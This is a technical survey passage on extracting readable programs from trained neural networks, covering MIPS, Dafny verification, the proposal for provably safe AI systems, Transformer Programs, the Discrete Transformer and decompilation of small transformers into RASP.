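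A controller with only three memory states can still be long, because its table has an entry for every combination of memory state and observation. The drone problem has 889 observations, so its table has 2,667 entries. Another problem has about 158,000 observations, so its table has roughly 474,000.

The controllers performed worse when a single policy had to handle thousands of variants of a problem. On one such task, the gap between network and controller widened as the network improved. When Hudák and colleagues let the imitating network keep a continuous memory, it performed about as well as the original network, so the small number of memory states caused the gap.

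## Python code from recurrent networks

An automaton lists its transitions one by one, so its table can be huge even when a short formula would generate every entry. For example, a machine that reports the running total of a list of numbers needs a separate state for every possible total. A program needs only one variable and an instruction to add the next number to it. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, developed a weight-based method that looks for such formulas inside a trained recurrent network and assembles them into Python code. They call it MIPS, for mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis. (Mechanistic interpretability is research on the internal steps by which networks compute their outputs.)

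MIPS handles tasks that turn one or two lists of bits or whole numbers into a new list. At each step, a function f updates the network's hidden state h, and a second function g turns h into an output. Both f and g are small feedforward networks, and the aim is to replace them with formulas.

### Training the smallest network that works

Small networks leave less to decipher, so MIPS first searches for the smallest one that can do the task. Five numbers describe a network's size: the length of the hidden state, and the width and depth of f and of g. MIPS ranks the roughly 75 million combinations, with depth counting most, then the length of the hidden state, then width. It trains five networks at each size it tries, starting from different random weights. If none of them gets a test batch of 65,536 lists entirely right, it moves to a larger size. Once a network succeeds, MIPS narrows down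 the smallest size that works by repeatedly halving the range of candidate sizes.

A network that errs on one list in 100,000 has about an even chance of getting every list in the batch right, so a perfect batch does not guarantee a perfect network.

About a quarter of the 62 tasks in the benchmark needed only one hidden number. The largest hidden state had 81 numbers, for a task that reduces a row of grey pixels to black and white. The sizes often make sense given what the network must store. For example, the smallest network that outputs the number from k steps back has k + 1 hidden numbers, to hold the current number and the k before it.

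### Tidying the weights

Different weights can produce identical behaviour. To compute a running total, one network might add 3x to its hidden number for each input x and divide by 3 for the output, while another might add x and output the hidden number directly. Training starts from random weights, so it won't necessarily arrive at the simpler version.

The same freedom exists with more hidden numbers. Suppose that f is linear, so that

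h(t) = W h(t−1) + V x(t) + b,

and that g begins by computing U h(t) + c. Take any invertible matrix A, and replace W with AWA⁻¹, V with AV, b with Ab and U with UA⁻¹. The new hidden vector is then A times the old one at every step. The output network undoes the change, because UA⁻¹ times Ah equals Uh, so every output stays the same.

MIPS uses this freedom to bring the weights into a standard form, in five steps:

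1. **Whitening** rescales the hidden space so that the hidden vectors spread equally in all directions. Its only purpose is to make the next step numerically stable.
2. **Jordan normal form** makes W as close to diagonal as possible. In a diagonal matrix, each hidden number depends only on its own previous value. Some matrices cannot take this form. To remember the previous input, for instance, one hidden number has to receive another's old value. The Jordan form allows this by placing a 1 just above the diagonal.
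3. **The Toeplitz step** simplifies V, which controls how inputs enter the hidden state. It uses a family of matrices, constant along each diagonal and zero below the main one, that leave W as it is.
4. **De-biasing** removes any part of b that W would erase at the next step. Such a part can affect only the current output, so MIPS moves it into the constant c.
5. **Rounding** replaces every weight within 0.01 of a whole number by that number.

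If f is not linear, MIPS calculates W as if the activation functions were absent. It still applies A and its inverse in matching places, so the behaviour does not change.

Rounding, by contrast, changes the weights slightly instead of rewriting the same computation. This is harmless if the weights were converging to whole numbers and training stopped just before they got there. De-biasing is also slightly approximate, because it treats very small effects of W as zero.

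The steps greatly simplified the program for adding up the last five numbers. Without them, the program starts with values such as 198 and 483 and updates each of its five variables with a different mixture of the others. In the simplified program, the variables form a queue in which each takes the value of the one before it and the first takes the new input. The program outputs their sum.

### Finding whole numbers in the hidden states

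Earlier methods grouped hidden vectors into clusters and labeled each cluster as a state. MIPS also uses the clusters' positions, because they can show what the states represent.

Suppose that a network has one hidden number, which takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are 1.5, 3.0, 4.5 and 6.0, all multiples of 1.5. MIPS finds this spacing with Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor, which divides repeatedly and keeps the remainder. Subtracting multiples of 1.5 leaves an offset of 0.2:

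| Hidden value | Whole number | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 1 | 1.5 × 1 + 0.2 |
| 3.2 | 2 | 1.5 × 2 + 0.2 |
| 6.2 | 4 | 1.5 × 4 + 0.2 |
| 7.7 | 5 | 1.5 × 5 + 0.2 |

The number 3 is missing because no hidden state in the sample had the value 4.7. Michaud and colleagues call this procedure an integer autoencoder because it compresses hidden states into integers and can approximately rebuild the states from them.

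Real hidden values contain noise, which can ruin an exact calculation. If the third value were 6.23, its gap from 1.7 would be 4.53, and dividing that by 1.5 would leave a remainder of 0.03. Since 0.03 goes into 1.5 exactly fifty times, Euclid's algorithm would return a spacing of 0.03. MIPS therefore treats small remainders as zero. It tries many thresholds and keeps the result with the shortest description. Choosing by description length favours small whole numbers and small errors.

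When a network has several hidden numbers, its hidden vectors may lie on a lattice, a regular grid that can be stretched and slanted. MIPS then applies Euclid's algorithm to the areas or volumes of the grid's cells. If f is linear, MIPS can compute the grid's directions from the weights. An input moves the hidden vector by V when it arrives, by WV one step later and by W²V after that. In a network that adds the last two numbers, V and WV are large and the later terms are almost zero, so the grid has two directions, one for each remembered number.

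Any point on such a grid can serve as zero, and either direction can count as positive. This explains why some correct programs look strange. For example, the program for a running total starts a variable at 884, subtracts each input, and outputs 884 minus the variable.

To extract bits, MIPS looks for a number of clusters that is a power of two. Four clusters can represent two bits, but it is not always clear from their positions which cluster is 00 and which is 01. MIPS tries every assignment and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. There are 24 assignments for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 2 × 10^13 for four. This may be why MIPS succeeded at determining whether the last two or three bits contain an odd number of 1s but failed for the last four, which requires at least 16 distinct hidden states.

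### From tables to formulas

Once the hidden states are bits or whole numbers, f and g are lookup tables. MIPS turns the tables into code by symbolic regression, a search for the simplest formula that fits a table of inputs and outputs.

For bits, MIPS can always list the cases in which the output is 1. If the order of the inputs doesn't matter, it also writes the function as a condition on how many inputs are 1, and keeps the shorter version. For whole numbers, it first checks whether the function is linear. If not, it tries every formula of up to six symbols, built from variables, constants and operations such as addition, multiplication, remainder and absolute value. A formula has to fit 100 examples exactly. MIPS then places the formulas in a standard Python loop that goes through the input list.

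The most striking result is a program that adds two binary numbers. With clearer variable names and slightly condensed, it is:

```
out, carry = 0, 0
for s, t in zip(first, second):
    out, carry = carry ^ s ^ t, carry + s + t > 1
    result.append(out)
```

The symbol ^ stands for "exclusive or", which gives 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. The lists start with the ones digit. To add 6 (binary 110) and 3 (binary 11), the program takes four steps:

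| Step | s | t | Carry coming in | Output | Carry going out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output, read from bottom to top, is 1001, or 9. Schoolchildren use the same method to add decimal numbers, and engineers call it a ripple-carry adder. The training data contained only the numbers and their sums, so the network developed the carry on its own. Its hidden vectors formed four tight clusters, one for each combination of output bit and carry bit.

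Correct programs are not always this readable. The program for bitwise AND should need only "s and t", but one of its update rules is a list of six cases with four conditions each.

### Results on 62 tasks

Michaud and colleagues compared MIPS with GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest language model when they ran the test in January 2024. They counted a task as solved if the resulting Python program was always correct.

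| | MIPS solved | MIPS failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo solved | 19 | 11 |
| GPT-4 Turbo failed | 13 | 19 |

MIPS solved 32 tasks and GPT-4 Turbo solved 30. The 13 tasks that only MIPS solved include binary addition and three simulations of Newton's laws of motion.

MIPS and GPT-4 Turbo worked from very different information. GPT-4 Turbo received lists of ten inputs and outputs with no description of the task, and had three attempts to find the rule and write the code. Each network trained on at least 10,000 batches of 4,096 lists, or about 41 million lists. Much stronger language models have long since replaced GPT-4 Turbo, so its failures don't indicate what language models can do now. Michaud and colleagues wanted to know whether the two approaches complement each other, and they point out that their benchmark could never show MIPS to be better than language models in general.

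The 52% success rate also depends on which tasks are in the benchmark. Michaud and colleagues discarded every task on which their networks failed to reach 100% accuracy, so the rate covers only tasks these networks could learn. The published version, *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), adds that they kept at most six tasks from any group of similar ones. Even so, 13 of the 32 solved tasks require only returning a recent number or adding up the last few.

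The networks behind the successes were very simple. Going by the sizes that Michaud and colleagues list, 21 of the 32 were entirely linear, with no activation function. One of these computes bitwise OR, which is not a linear function. Its test error matches the error that outputs of 0.25 for two 0s, 0.75 for a 0 and a 1, and 1.25 for two 1s would give, and these outputs round to the correct answers.

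This example also shows why "solved" measures accuracy rather than fidelity. The program for OR outputs exactly 0 or 1, so it agrees with the network only after rounding. Since the networks had perfect scores on a large test batch, correct programs must agree with them on nearly all similar lists, at least after rounding. The benchmark does not test whether the programs and networks still agree on longer lists or larger numbers.

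### Noisy lattices and continuous variables

Michaud and colleagues identify two main reasons for the failures. The first is that the hidden states almost form a lattice, but noise or non-linearity distorts it. This happened with a task that subtracts the absolute value of the previous number from that of the current one. The integer autoencoder assigned the wrong whole number in a few cases. A person could see the rule in the resulting table despite the errors, but MIPS accepts only formulas that fit every example it checks. Training on a smaller range of numbers might help.

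The second reason is that some networks store information in continuous variables. In one group of tasks, the network must report which number has occurred most often so far. To choose between 0 and 1, it could keep a value that rises with every 1 and falls with every 0. The steps need not be equal, as long as the value ends up on the right side of a threshold. If they are unequal, the hidden values do not lie on a lattice, and no assignment of whole numbers describes them. Michaud and colleagues suggest adding variables with decimal places to the programs. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, later extracted programs for some continuous tasks from transformers built for the purpose.

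A small change to a task could make MIPS fail. MIPS found the program that adds up numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 3, but it failed for division by 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, although the correct programs differ only in the divisor. The networks grew from one hidden number for division by 3 to 67 for division by 8. Size was not the only obstacle, because MIPS also failed on the task of telling whether the number of bits read so far is odd, for which a linear network with one hidden number was enough.

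### Proving the adder correct

Unlike tests, a proof can cover every input. Michaud and colleagues translated the adder into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer specifies what must be true before and after the program runs, and Dafny tries to prove that the code meets that specification.

To verify a loop, Dafny needs an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. The adder's invariant is that the carry has the right value for the digits read so far and that every output digit so far is correct. Dafny checks that this holds at the start and that each pass preserves it, so all the digits are correct at the end. Dafny also confirmed that the result always equals that of its own addition.

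Michaud and colleagues describe this as a proof for any binary numbers, but their published code covers only ten-digit numbers, which form 2^20 pairs, or about a million. Like the Python program, the code drops a carry from the last digit, so 1,023 plus 1 gives 0.

The proof applies directly only to the Dafny code. It extends to the Python program if the translation was faithful, and to the network only if the network and the program give the same answers. If they disagreed on one pair in a million, the program would still be proved correct, but the network would be wrong on that pair. Bastani and colleagues' proof for toy Pong had the same limit, since it covered the repaired tree but not the original network.

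Running the network on every pair of ten-digit numbers would easily close this gap, since there are only 16 times as many pairs as inputs in one test batch. But then the proof would be unnecessary, because one could check the outputs directly against the right answers. Proofs are most useful when there are too many inputs to try. There are about 3 × 10^38 pairs of 64-digit binary numbers, and the invariant would work just as well for them, but a network trained on ten digits might fail because small errors in its hidden state could build up over the longer lists.

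Michaud and colleagues did the Dafny work by hand and hoped that others would automate it. Language models now do much of this kind of work. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models' success rate at proving existing Dafny programs correct had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. Given only a formal specification, the models wrote both the program and the proof successfully on 82% of Dafny tasks. Neither result involves comparing a program with a neural network.

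### The case for replacing networks with verified code

MIPS was a first step towards a larger plan that Max Tegmark, one of the developers of MIPS, had proposed with Steve Omohundro in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argue that people can be sure of controlling very capable AI only if it runs on code with a mathematical proof of safety. They expect that this code will generally not be a neural network, because networks seem too messy to verify.

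Tegmark and Omohundro argue that networks are useful for learning an algorithm but unnecessary for running it. Networks learn well because their output changes smoothly with their weights, so training can always calculate which small adjustment would help. Programs can't be improved this way, and there are far too many possible programs to search through them all. Once trained, however, a network is just one way of carrying out a computation, and ordinary code could do the same work equally fast. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore propose to let networks discover algorithms, convert these into code, and prove that the code meets requirements written by people. Special hardware would run only code that has a valid proof.

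They see two ways to get the code. A language model could write it directly, as human scientists do when they turn their understanding into equations. But an AI that can put all its own knowledge into code might be so capable that safety measures would come too late. Alternatively, a second AI could examine the first one's weights and work out the algorithm, as MIPS does on a small scale.

If the code replaces the network, a proof about the code is enough, and the two need not be exactly equivalent. But the proof is useful only to the extent that the requirement describes what the code should do. The adder's requirement was easy to write because addition has an exact definition. Tegmark and Omohundro give machine translation as an example of a task where networks beat any code people know how to write, and a good translation has no comparable definition.

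The main published objection concerns this step. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the dangers of AI lie in the physical world. The engineers of the Perseverance Mars lander used a verification tool to rule out certain faults in its software, but they did not prove that the lander would touch down safely. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of a Mars mission's risk of failure.

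Dickson's main example is Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal for machines that make DNA only if it is provably safe. Predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Even with such a proof, a buyer could not easily confirm that the machine in front of them matched the one in the proof.

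One reader replied on the same page that Dickson had attacked an exaggerated version of the idea. Proving that a machine cannot make certain listed pathogens is a much narrower task than proving that a sequence is harmless. Omohundro also replied in the comments on Dickson's post that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be verified. This is a reasonable answer for a login system or a lock, whose rules people choose, but it does not help where harm depends on biology or on how people react, since nobody can redesign those to suit a proof.

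Others doubt that the learned behaviour will fit into code. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops a widely used tool for testing Python programs, welcomes verified software. But in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says it will not outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. If he is right, some tasks will still need networks, and those networks will need to be made safe in another way. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) similarly argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that complex systems cannot easily be reduced to simple mechanisms.

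The MIPS results cannot settle this disagreement. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan depends on extracting code for tasks that nobody knows how to program, but a programmer could have written each of MIPS's 32 correct programs in a few lines.

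## Transformers built so that code can be read from them

MIPS depends on a recurrent network applying the same small function at every step. Transformers don't work that way, and nobody has a general method for rewriting them as short programs. Several groups have therefore restricted the transformer before training so that each part can only perform operations that translate into code.

### Select and aggregate

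The starting point for these transformers is RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) proposed it in *Thinking Like Transformers* as a model of computation that would suit transformers the way finite automata suit recurrent networks. A RASP program handles the whole sequence at once. Some operations, such as adding 1 to every number, act on each position separately. Two others, select and aggregate, move information between positions.

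Select takes a key and a query for each position, compares every query with every key, and returns a table of yes-or-no answers. To reverse the word "hey", number its positions 0, 1 and 2. Each position's key is its own number, its query is 2 minus that number, and the comparison is "equal":

| Query from | Key 0 (h) | Key 1 (e) | Key 2 (y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 0 | no | no | yes |
| Position 1 | no | yes | no |
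| Position 2 | yes | no | no |

Aggregate takes this table and a sequence of values, here the letters, and collects the selected value in each row, which gives "yeh". If a row selects several numbers, aggregate averages them. For example, if the values are 10, 20 and 30, and the three rows select the first value, the first two and all three, it returns 10, 15 and 20.

Select corresponds to a transformer's attention pattern, aggregate corresponds to the mixing of values, and the position-by-position operations correspond to the layers between the attention layers. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) used this correspondence in *Tracr*, a compiler that turns human-written programs into transformer weights.

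### Why ordinary transformers resist translation

Going from weights to a program is much harder. A transformer stores what it has computed at each position as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. A feature, such as "this word is a place name", typically corresponds to a direction in that space rather than one number in the list. If there are more features than dimensions, their directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition.

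*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates this with five directions in a plane. If they are evenly spaced, neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so a feature with strength 1 also produces a reading of cos 72°, or about 0.31, along each neighbouring direction, even if the neighbouring features are absent. A formula fitted to any one reading would describe a mixture of features.

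Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Units that respond to several features don't prove it, because if two features are at right angles, rotating the whole space by 45° also makes every unit respond to both. That rotation can be undone without losing information, but someone extracting a program would have to find it first.

### Transformer Programs

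*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) avoids the problem by giving each variable its own slots. A variable with ten possible values gets ten slots, one of which holds a 1 while the others hold 0. Each attention head (one of the units that carry out attention) reads a key, a query and a value variable and writes its result into new slots, so no variable overwrites or overlaps with an earlier one.

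In one type of attention head, each query value matches exactly one key value. The head attends only to the nearest position with that key value, or to the start of the sequence if there is none. This is hard attention, whereas standard attention takes a weighted average over many positions. A second type of head counts matches, and the feed-forward layers become lookup tables with two inputs.

One small example has two heads and learns to continue sequences such as a1b2b2a, where the answer is 1 because 1 followed the earlier a. The first head copies the previous symbol to each position, so each number is stored with the letter before it. The second head finds a number stored with the current letter and copies it. This program was correct on the whole test set.

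Finding such rules requires a search over discrete choices, which ordinary training cannot do directly. The first head in this example chooses each of its three inputs from two variables and matches each of ten query values to one of ten key values, which gives 2³ × 10¹⁰, or 80 billion, possible settings. Friedman and colleagues therefore start training with mixtures of the options. Each option has an adjustable score s, and its share of the mixture is proportional to e^(s/T), where T is the temperature. They also add random noise to the scores so that training tries different options.

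Without the noise, two options with scores of 2 and 1 have shares of 58% and 42% at the initial temperature of 3. At the final temperature of 0.01, the first option's share is almost 100%. After training, the method keeps the highest-scoring option for each choice and prints each head as a Python function with a list of if-statements. A final table of numerical weights turns the program's variables into scores for the possible answers.

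Friedman and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks that Weiss and colleagues had used to illustrate RASP. Inputs had at most 16 symbols for the bracket tasks and 8 for the others. The last column gives the program's length before and after automatic shortening:

| Task | Symbols correct | Lines of Python |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | 99.79% | 1,893 / 713 |
| Count how often each symbol occurs | 100% | 324 / 160 |
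| Count how many distinct symbols are equally frequent | 98.40% | 1,309 / 423 |
| Sort | 99.83% | 1,503 / 635 |
| Rank symbols by frequency | 75.69% | 1,880 / 666 |
| Check brackets of one type | 99.30% | 9,975 / 892 |
| Check brackets of two types | 99.09% | 5,406 / 733 |

The programs rarely resemble what a person would write. One sorting program combines many rules of thumb. For example, one of its heads looks for a 1 when filling an early position and a 4 when filling a later one. Finding a 1 raises the score for putting a 1 near the start.

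Ordinary transformers were more accurate on all of these tasks except the two counting ones, probably because Transformer Programs have counting built in. With 16 possible symbols and inputs of up to 16 symbols, accuracy fell for both kinds of network, but it fell much more for Transformer Programs. In the hardest setting, the gap between the two exceeded 50 percentage points.

The two were closer on real text. The Transformer Program scored 76.1 at finding names in news articles, compared with 70.5 for a small ordinary transformer. These are F1 scores, which account for both missed names and false alarms. The Transformer Program also roughly matched the ordinary transformer on three of four text classification tasks. But on two of those three, a simple method that ignores word order did about as well as either, so those two tasks hardly test what a transformer adds.

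### Why the programs fail on longer inputs

A restricted network can fail at a task it is able to represent because training doesn't find the right setting of its parts. This happens with string reversal, which a short program with two heads can do at any length. Trained from random starting weights on strings of up to 16 symbols, a network large enough for this program got only about 24% of symbols right. When Friedman and colleagues set the attention rules and the choice of inputs by hand, training found the rest, and two of three runs reached 99.9%. The two heads have four of these hand-set parts in total, and leaving any one of three of them to chance kept accuracy below 45%.

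*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) reports another weakness in the training. At one point during training on addition, a network that still used mixtures got 90.5% of sums entirely right, but the program extracted from it then got 14.2%. The network had come to depend on the mixtures, and extraction replaced them with single choices.

They also scored complete answers instead of single symbols. Their best program for ranking by frequency got 82.9% of symbols right but only 16.5% of complete answers.

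Readable code did help Lee and colleagues find the cause of some errors. One counting program had a perfect test score but answered 6 when given seven copies of the symbol 4. The code showed that the program counted to seven correctly, but its list of possible answers ended at 6 because no training example had required a 7. After adding examples with high counts, they retrained five networks, which made no errors on any of the 335,922 possible inputs.

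The ranking program was much harder to follow, with 2,145 lines and 96 learned components. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, it should have returned 4, 3, 1 but returned 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the second 4 to a count that was itself correct. Without that count, 3 would have beaten 4 by 15.89 to 15.80, but the count subtracted 8.58 from the score for 3 and only 1.45 from the score for 4. They could explain this mistake but could not recover the program's overall method.

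Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025) tried to improve both training and readability in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*. They made three changes:

- late in training, unlikely options can get a share of exactly zero;
- attention can blend the fixed matching rule with a graded score;
- counting heads take positions into account.

On ranking by frequency, accuracy rose from 76.4% to 80.8%, and program length, measured in active rules and operations instead of printed lines, fell from 1,334 to 894. The largest gain, from 66.8% to 91.8% on the second counting task, is less impressive because Friedman and colleagues had reported 98.4% with the original method. When Lee and colleagues applied the changes to ranking, average accuracy per symbol fell from 81.8% to 65.0%.

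### The Discrete Transformer

Transformer Programs describe arithmetic case by case. The Discrete Transformer, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Weights to Code*, aims to produce formulas instead. Its variables are ordinary numbers, including decimals, and each part of the network appends its result as a new variable. There are two kinds of parts:

- An attention head acts as a pointer. It picks one position and copies a number from there without changing it.
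- An arithmetic module is a tiny network that takes two variables and returns one number.

The output is a weighted sum of all the variables. As in Transformer Programs, the network starts with mixtures, which must become single choices as the temperature falls, here from 10 to 0.1.

Extraction then treats the two kinds of parts differently:

1. For each attention head, test two hypotheses on recorded data. The head may always copy from a fixed number of places back, or it may copy the largest or smallest of the last few numbers.
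2. For each arithmetic module, record its inputs and outputs and use symbolic regression to find a formula.
3. Start from the output, drop variables with very small weights, and replace each remaining variable with its definition until only the inputs are left.

In one task, the network reports whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1, which is the parity of the two bits. These are the central lines of the extracted code, where V0 holds the current bit at each position:

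```
V1[1:] = V0[:-1]
V2[1:] = V0[:-1]
V3 = ((V1 + -0.41) * ((V0 - 0.41) * 3.57)) + -0.61
output = -0.56 * V3 + 0.17 * V0 + 0.10 * V2 + 0.07 * V1
```

The first two lines both fetch the previous bit, so one head is redundant. Write x for the current bit and y for the previous one. Multiplying out the third line gives

V3 ≈ 3.57xy − 1.46x − 1.46y − 0.01.

Multiplying this by −0.56 and adding the other terms gives

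output ≈ 0.99x + 0.99y − 2.00xy + 0.01.

The printed coefficients are rounded, and the formula simplifies to x + y − 2xy. It gives 0 for two 0s, 1 for a 0 and a 1, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 for two 1s.

### Results and failures

Zhang and colleagues tested 24 tasks with whole-number answers, mostly from the MIPS benchmark. They left out tasks whose rules don't fit into a formula of fixed size, such as recognising palindromes. After rounding, the extracted programs were always right on 20 tasks. MIPS had solved 21 of the same 24. The four failures were:

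| Task | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|
| Binary division by 3 | 0.67 |
| Motion in a magnetic field | 0.02 |
| Balanced brackets | 0.98 |
| Binary addition | 0.99 |

MIPS had also failed on the first three but solved binary addition. In all four cases, the program's mean squared error is close to the network's training error (both are 0.22 for division by 3). So the networks had probably failed to learn these tasks, and the extraction reproduced their failure.

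Five further tasks involve decimals, which MIPS cannot handle. The typical error was about 0.0000004 for a moving average that gives recent values more weight, and 0.009 for the height of a falling object. It was below 0.001 for the other three, including a damped oscillation.

Some of the programs are less general than their formulas suggest. To compute running totals, the network reads ten numbers and then produces the totals one by one. Its code adds the latest total to the number nine places back, which is the correct number only when the list has ten numbers. The corresponding MIPS program loops through a list of any length.

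### What the restriction costs

The code matches these networks because their restrictions let them compute little else. The code for a Transformer Program just writes out the choices fixed during training. Extracting code from a Discrete Transformer requires some inference from recorded data, but each part is so simple that a formula usually fits it almost exactly.

The same restrictions also influence which algorithm the network learns. The Discrete Transformer normally uses arithmetic to find the larger of two numbers, but without arithmetic modules it learned to point at the larger number. On a task that simulates a spring, it normally computes each position from the previous two. When Zhang and colleagues hid those two positions, it learned an equivalent formula that uses the position three steps back. An ordinary transformer trained on the same data might use any of these methods or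 a different one.

Sometimes the restricted network can't have learned the same function as an ordinary transformer. If two networks differ in accuracy by 50 percentage points, they must give different answers on at least half of the inputs. In the hardest setting that Friedman and colleagues tested, the program's fidelity to the ordinary transformer was therefore below 50%, although it matched the restricted network it was read from. Such a program is useful to someone who plans to run the restricted network, but it is poor evidence about how an ordinary transformer works.

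Zhang and colleagues write that their design "intentionally trades expressivity for interpretability". A pointer fetches one number and an arithmetic module combines two, whereas an ordinary attention head can average over a thousand positions in one layer. Tasks that require gathering information from many positions, or carrying a state along the sequence, may therefore need more layers as the sequence gets longer. A small network with two-input modules failed even on the parity of three bits, though it succeeded with three inputs per module.

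Loosening the restrictions can make the code harder to read. Transformer Programs match each query value to a single key value, which makes it awkward to express "less than", a comparison people often use in sorting programs. When Friedman and colleagues let a query value match several key values, accuracy stayed about the same and the programs became harder to understand.

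## Short programs from transformers trained in the ordinary way

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extract programs without such restrictions, from small transformers that have the same architecture as the language model GPT-2 and are trained in the ordinary way. They first rewrite the entire network as an equivalent program, which can be millions of lines long. They then delete every part that the program doesn't need.

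They wanted to test an idea about length generalisation, which means staying correct on inputs longer than any seen in training. Transformers do this on some tasks but not others. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) links the difference to C-RASP, a dialect of RASP whose programs count symbols and compare the counts. It proves, for an idealised form of training, that transformers generalise on the tasks that C-RASP programs can express. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) reports that, in experiments, transformers generalised on the tasks that have such a program and failed on the others. But a network could generalise without running a short C-RASP program, and nobody had extracted programs from trained networks to check.

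### One variable for every path

A transformer's vector at each position starts as the sum of one vector for the symbol and one for its position, and every attention head and feed-forward layer adds its output to that sum. After a few layers, the sum is too mixed to read. Huang and colleagues' dialect, D-RASP ("Decompiled RASP"), gives each of these vectors its own variable.

The first two variables, token and pos, are lists with a single 1 that marks the current symbol or position. Suppose a head in the first layer attends equally to three positions that hold a, a and b. The program stores the average of their token lists, which is 2/3 for a and 1/3 for b, and puts the head's weights into a matrix that it applies later. Averaging first and multiplying afterwards gives the same result as the network's own order. The stored list has one entry per symbol, so a reader can interpret it regardless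 of how many dimensions the network's vectors have.

If a head in the second layer averages these averages, the result is another variable. Each variable therefore corresponds to a path through the network, such as "token, then head 1 of layer 1, then head 3 of layer 2". Each feed-forward layer's output starts new paths.

Attention scores break up in the same way. In RASP, select gives a yes or no for each pair of positions, but in D-RASP it gives a number:

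score(i, s) = q(i)ᵀ A k(s).

Here q(i) is the query variable at position i, k(s) is the key variable at position s, and A is a matrix computed from the network's weights. If both variables are lists with a single 1 and 0s elsewhere, the formula looks up one entry of A. A head adds the scores for all pairs of variables and converts the totals into shares of attention, exactly as the transformer does.

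All this bookkeeping makes the program grow quickly. A network with one layer and four heads needs 56 lines:

- Each head needs four selects, because token and pos can each serve as query and as key, and two aggregates. Four heads need 24 lines.
- There are now ten variables, the original two and eight from the heads. Giving each its own feed-forward operation adds 10 lines and 10 variables.
- Each of the 20 variables contributes to the output, which takes 20 lines. Two more lines add a constant and compute the prediction.

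Each additional layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, and the number of selects grows with the square of the number of variables. The fourth layer starts with 2,000 variables, so its four heads need 4 × 2,000², or 16 million, selects. The complete four-layer program has 16,201,616 lines.

### Making normalisation linear

The paths stay separate only if contributions simply add up, and layer normalisation prevents this. Before a head or feed-forward layer reads a vector x, the network rescales it to

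γ(x − mean)/σ + β,

where σ is the standard deviation of the vector's entries, and γ and β are fixed after training. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the vectors (3, 1) and (5, 1) both become (1, −1), so the extra 2 in the second vector has no effect at all. In general, the effect of each contribution depends on all the others.

Huang and colleagues replace γ/σ with a constant, which makes the step linear. They prove that if this replacement leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, the D-RASP program computes exactly the same outputs as the network.

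They justify the assumption partly by an experiment on GPT-2. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed the division by σ from all four sizes of GPT-2 one step at a time, with further training in between. Removing every division at once ruined the models. After the gradual removal, the prediction loss on text like that used for the further training was between 2.5 and 3.1, only 0.01 to 0.07 higher than for models that received the same extra training and kept their normalisation. On a different collection of texts, the largest model's average loss was 130 because of a few sequences on which it was far too confident.

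This experiment shows that a network can learn to do without normalisation, but not that the original network never relied on it. In the original small GPT-2, Baroni and colleagues estimated each head's direct effect on the output as if normalisation were linear, and the estimates were off by about half on average. Huang and colleagues fit only the constants that replace γ/σ and do not retrain the attention weights, so their assumption can fail for any particular network, and for many it does.

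### Cutting millions of lines to three

To shorten the program, Huang and colleagues put an adjustable gate on each connection. Closing a gate replaces the variable that would pass through it with a constant, which carries no information about the input. Training adjusts the gates and constants together to minimise

D + λ × (number of open gates),

where D measures how far the pruned program's output probabilities differ from the network's. A larger λ makes each connection more expensive, so the program becomes shorter and usually less faithful. The researchers try many values of λ and keep the shortest program that passes their fidelity test.

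They avoid writing out the 16 million lines by pruning in stages. They first prune connections between whole heads and layers, then unfold what is left into paths and prune those, and finally prune individual pairs of variables in the attention scores.

They then try to replace each remaining matrix with a named one from a small library. "k==q" makes a position attend wherever the key equals the query, and "k==q-1" makes it attend to the previous position. The library also has functions for feed-forward operations, such as one that keeps only the largest entry of a list. If no named matrix fits, the method pushes the entries towards zero and whole numbers, and a person has to interpret the matrix from a picture.

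One task is to find the most frequent letter in a string. Pruning reduced the 56-line program and the 16-million-line program to the same three lines. Leaving out a detail about marker symbols, they are:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The empty brackets in the first line mean that every position gets equal attention, so a1 holds the share of each symbol in the input. For the string bab, with a marker at the start and a separator at the end, b has a share of 2/5 and a has 1/5. The second line uses these shares as scores for the possible answers, ignoring the marker and separator, so the answer is b. The final programs matched the one-layer network on 99% of inputs and the four-layer network on 100%, to the nearest percentage point.

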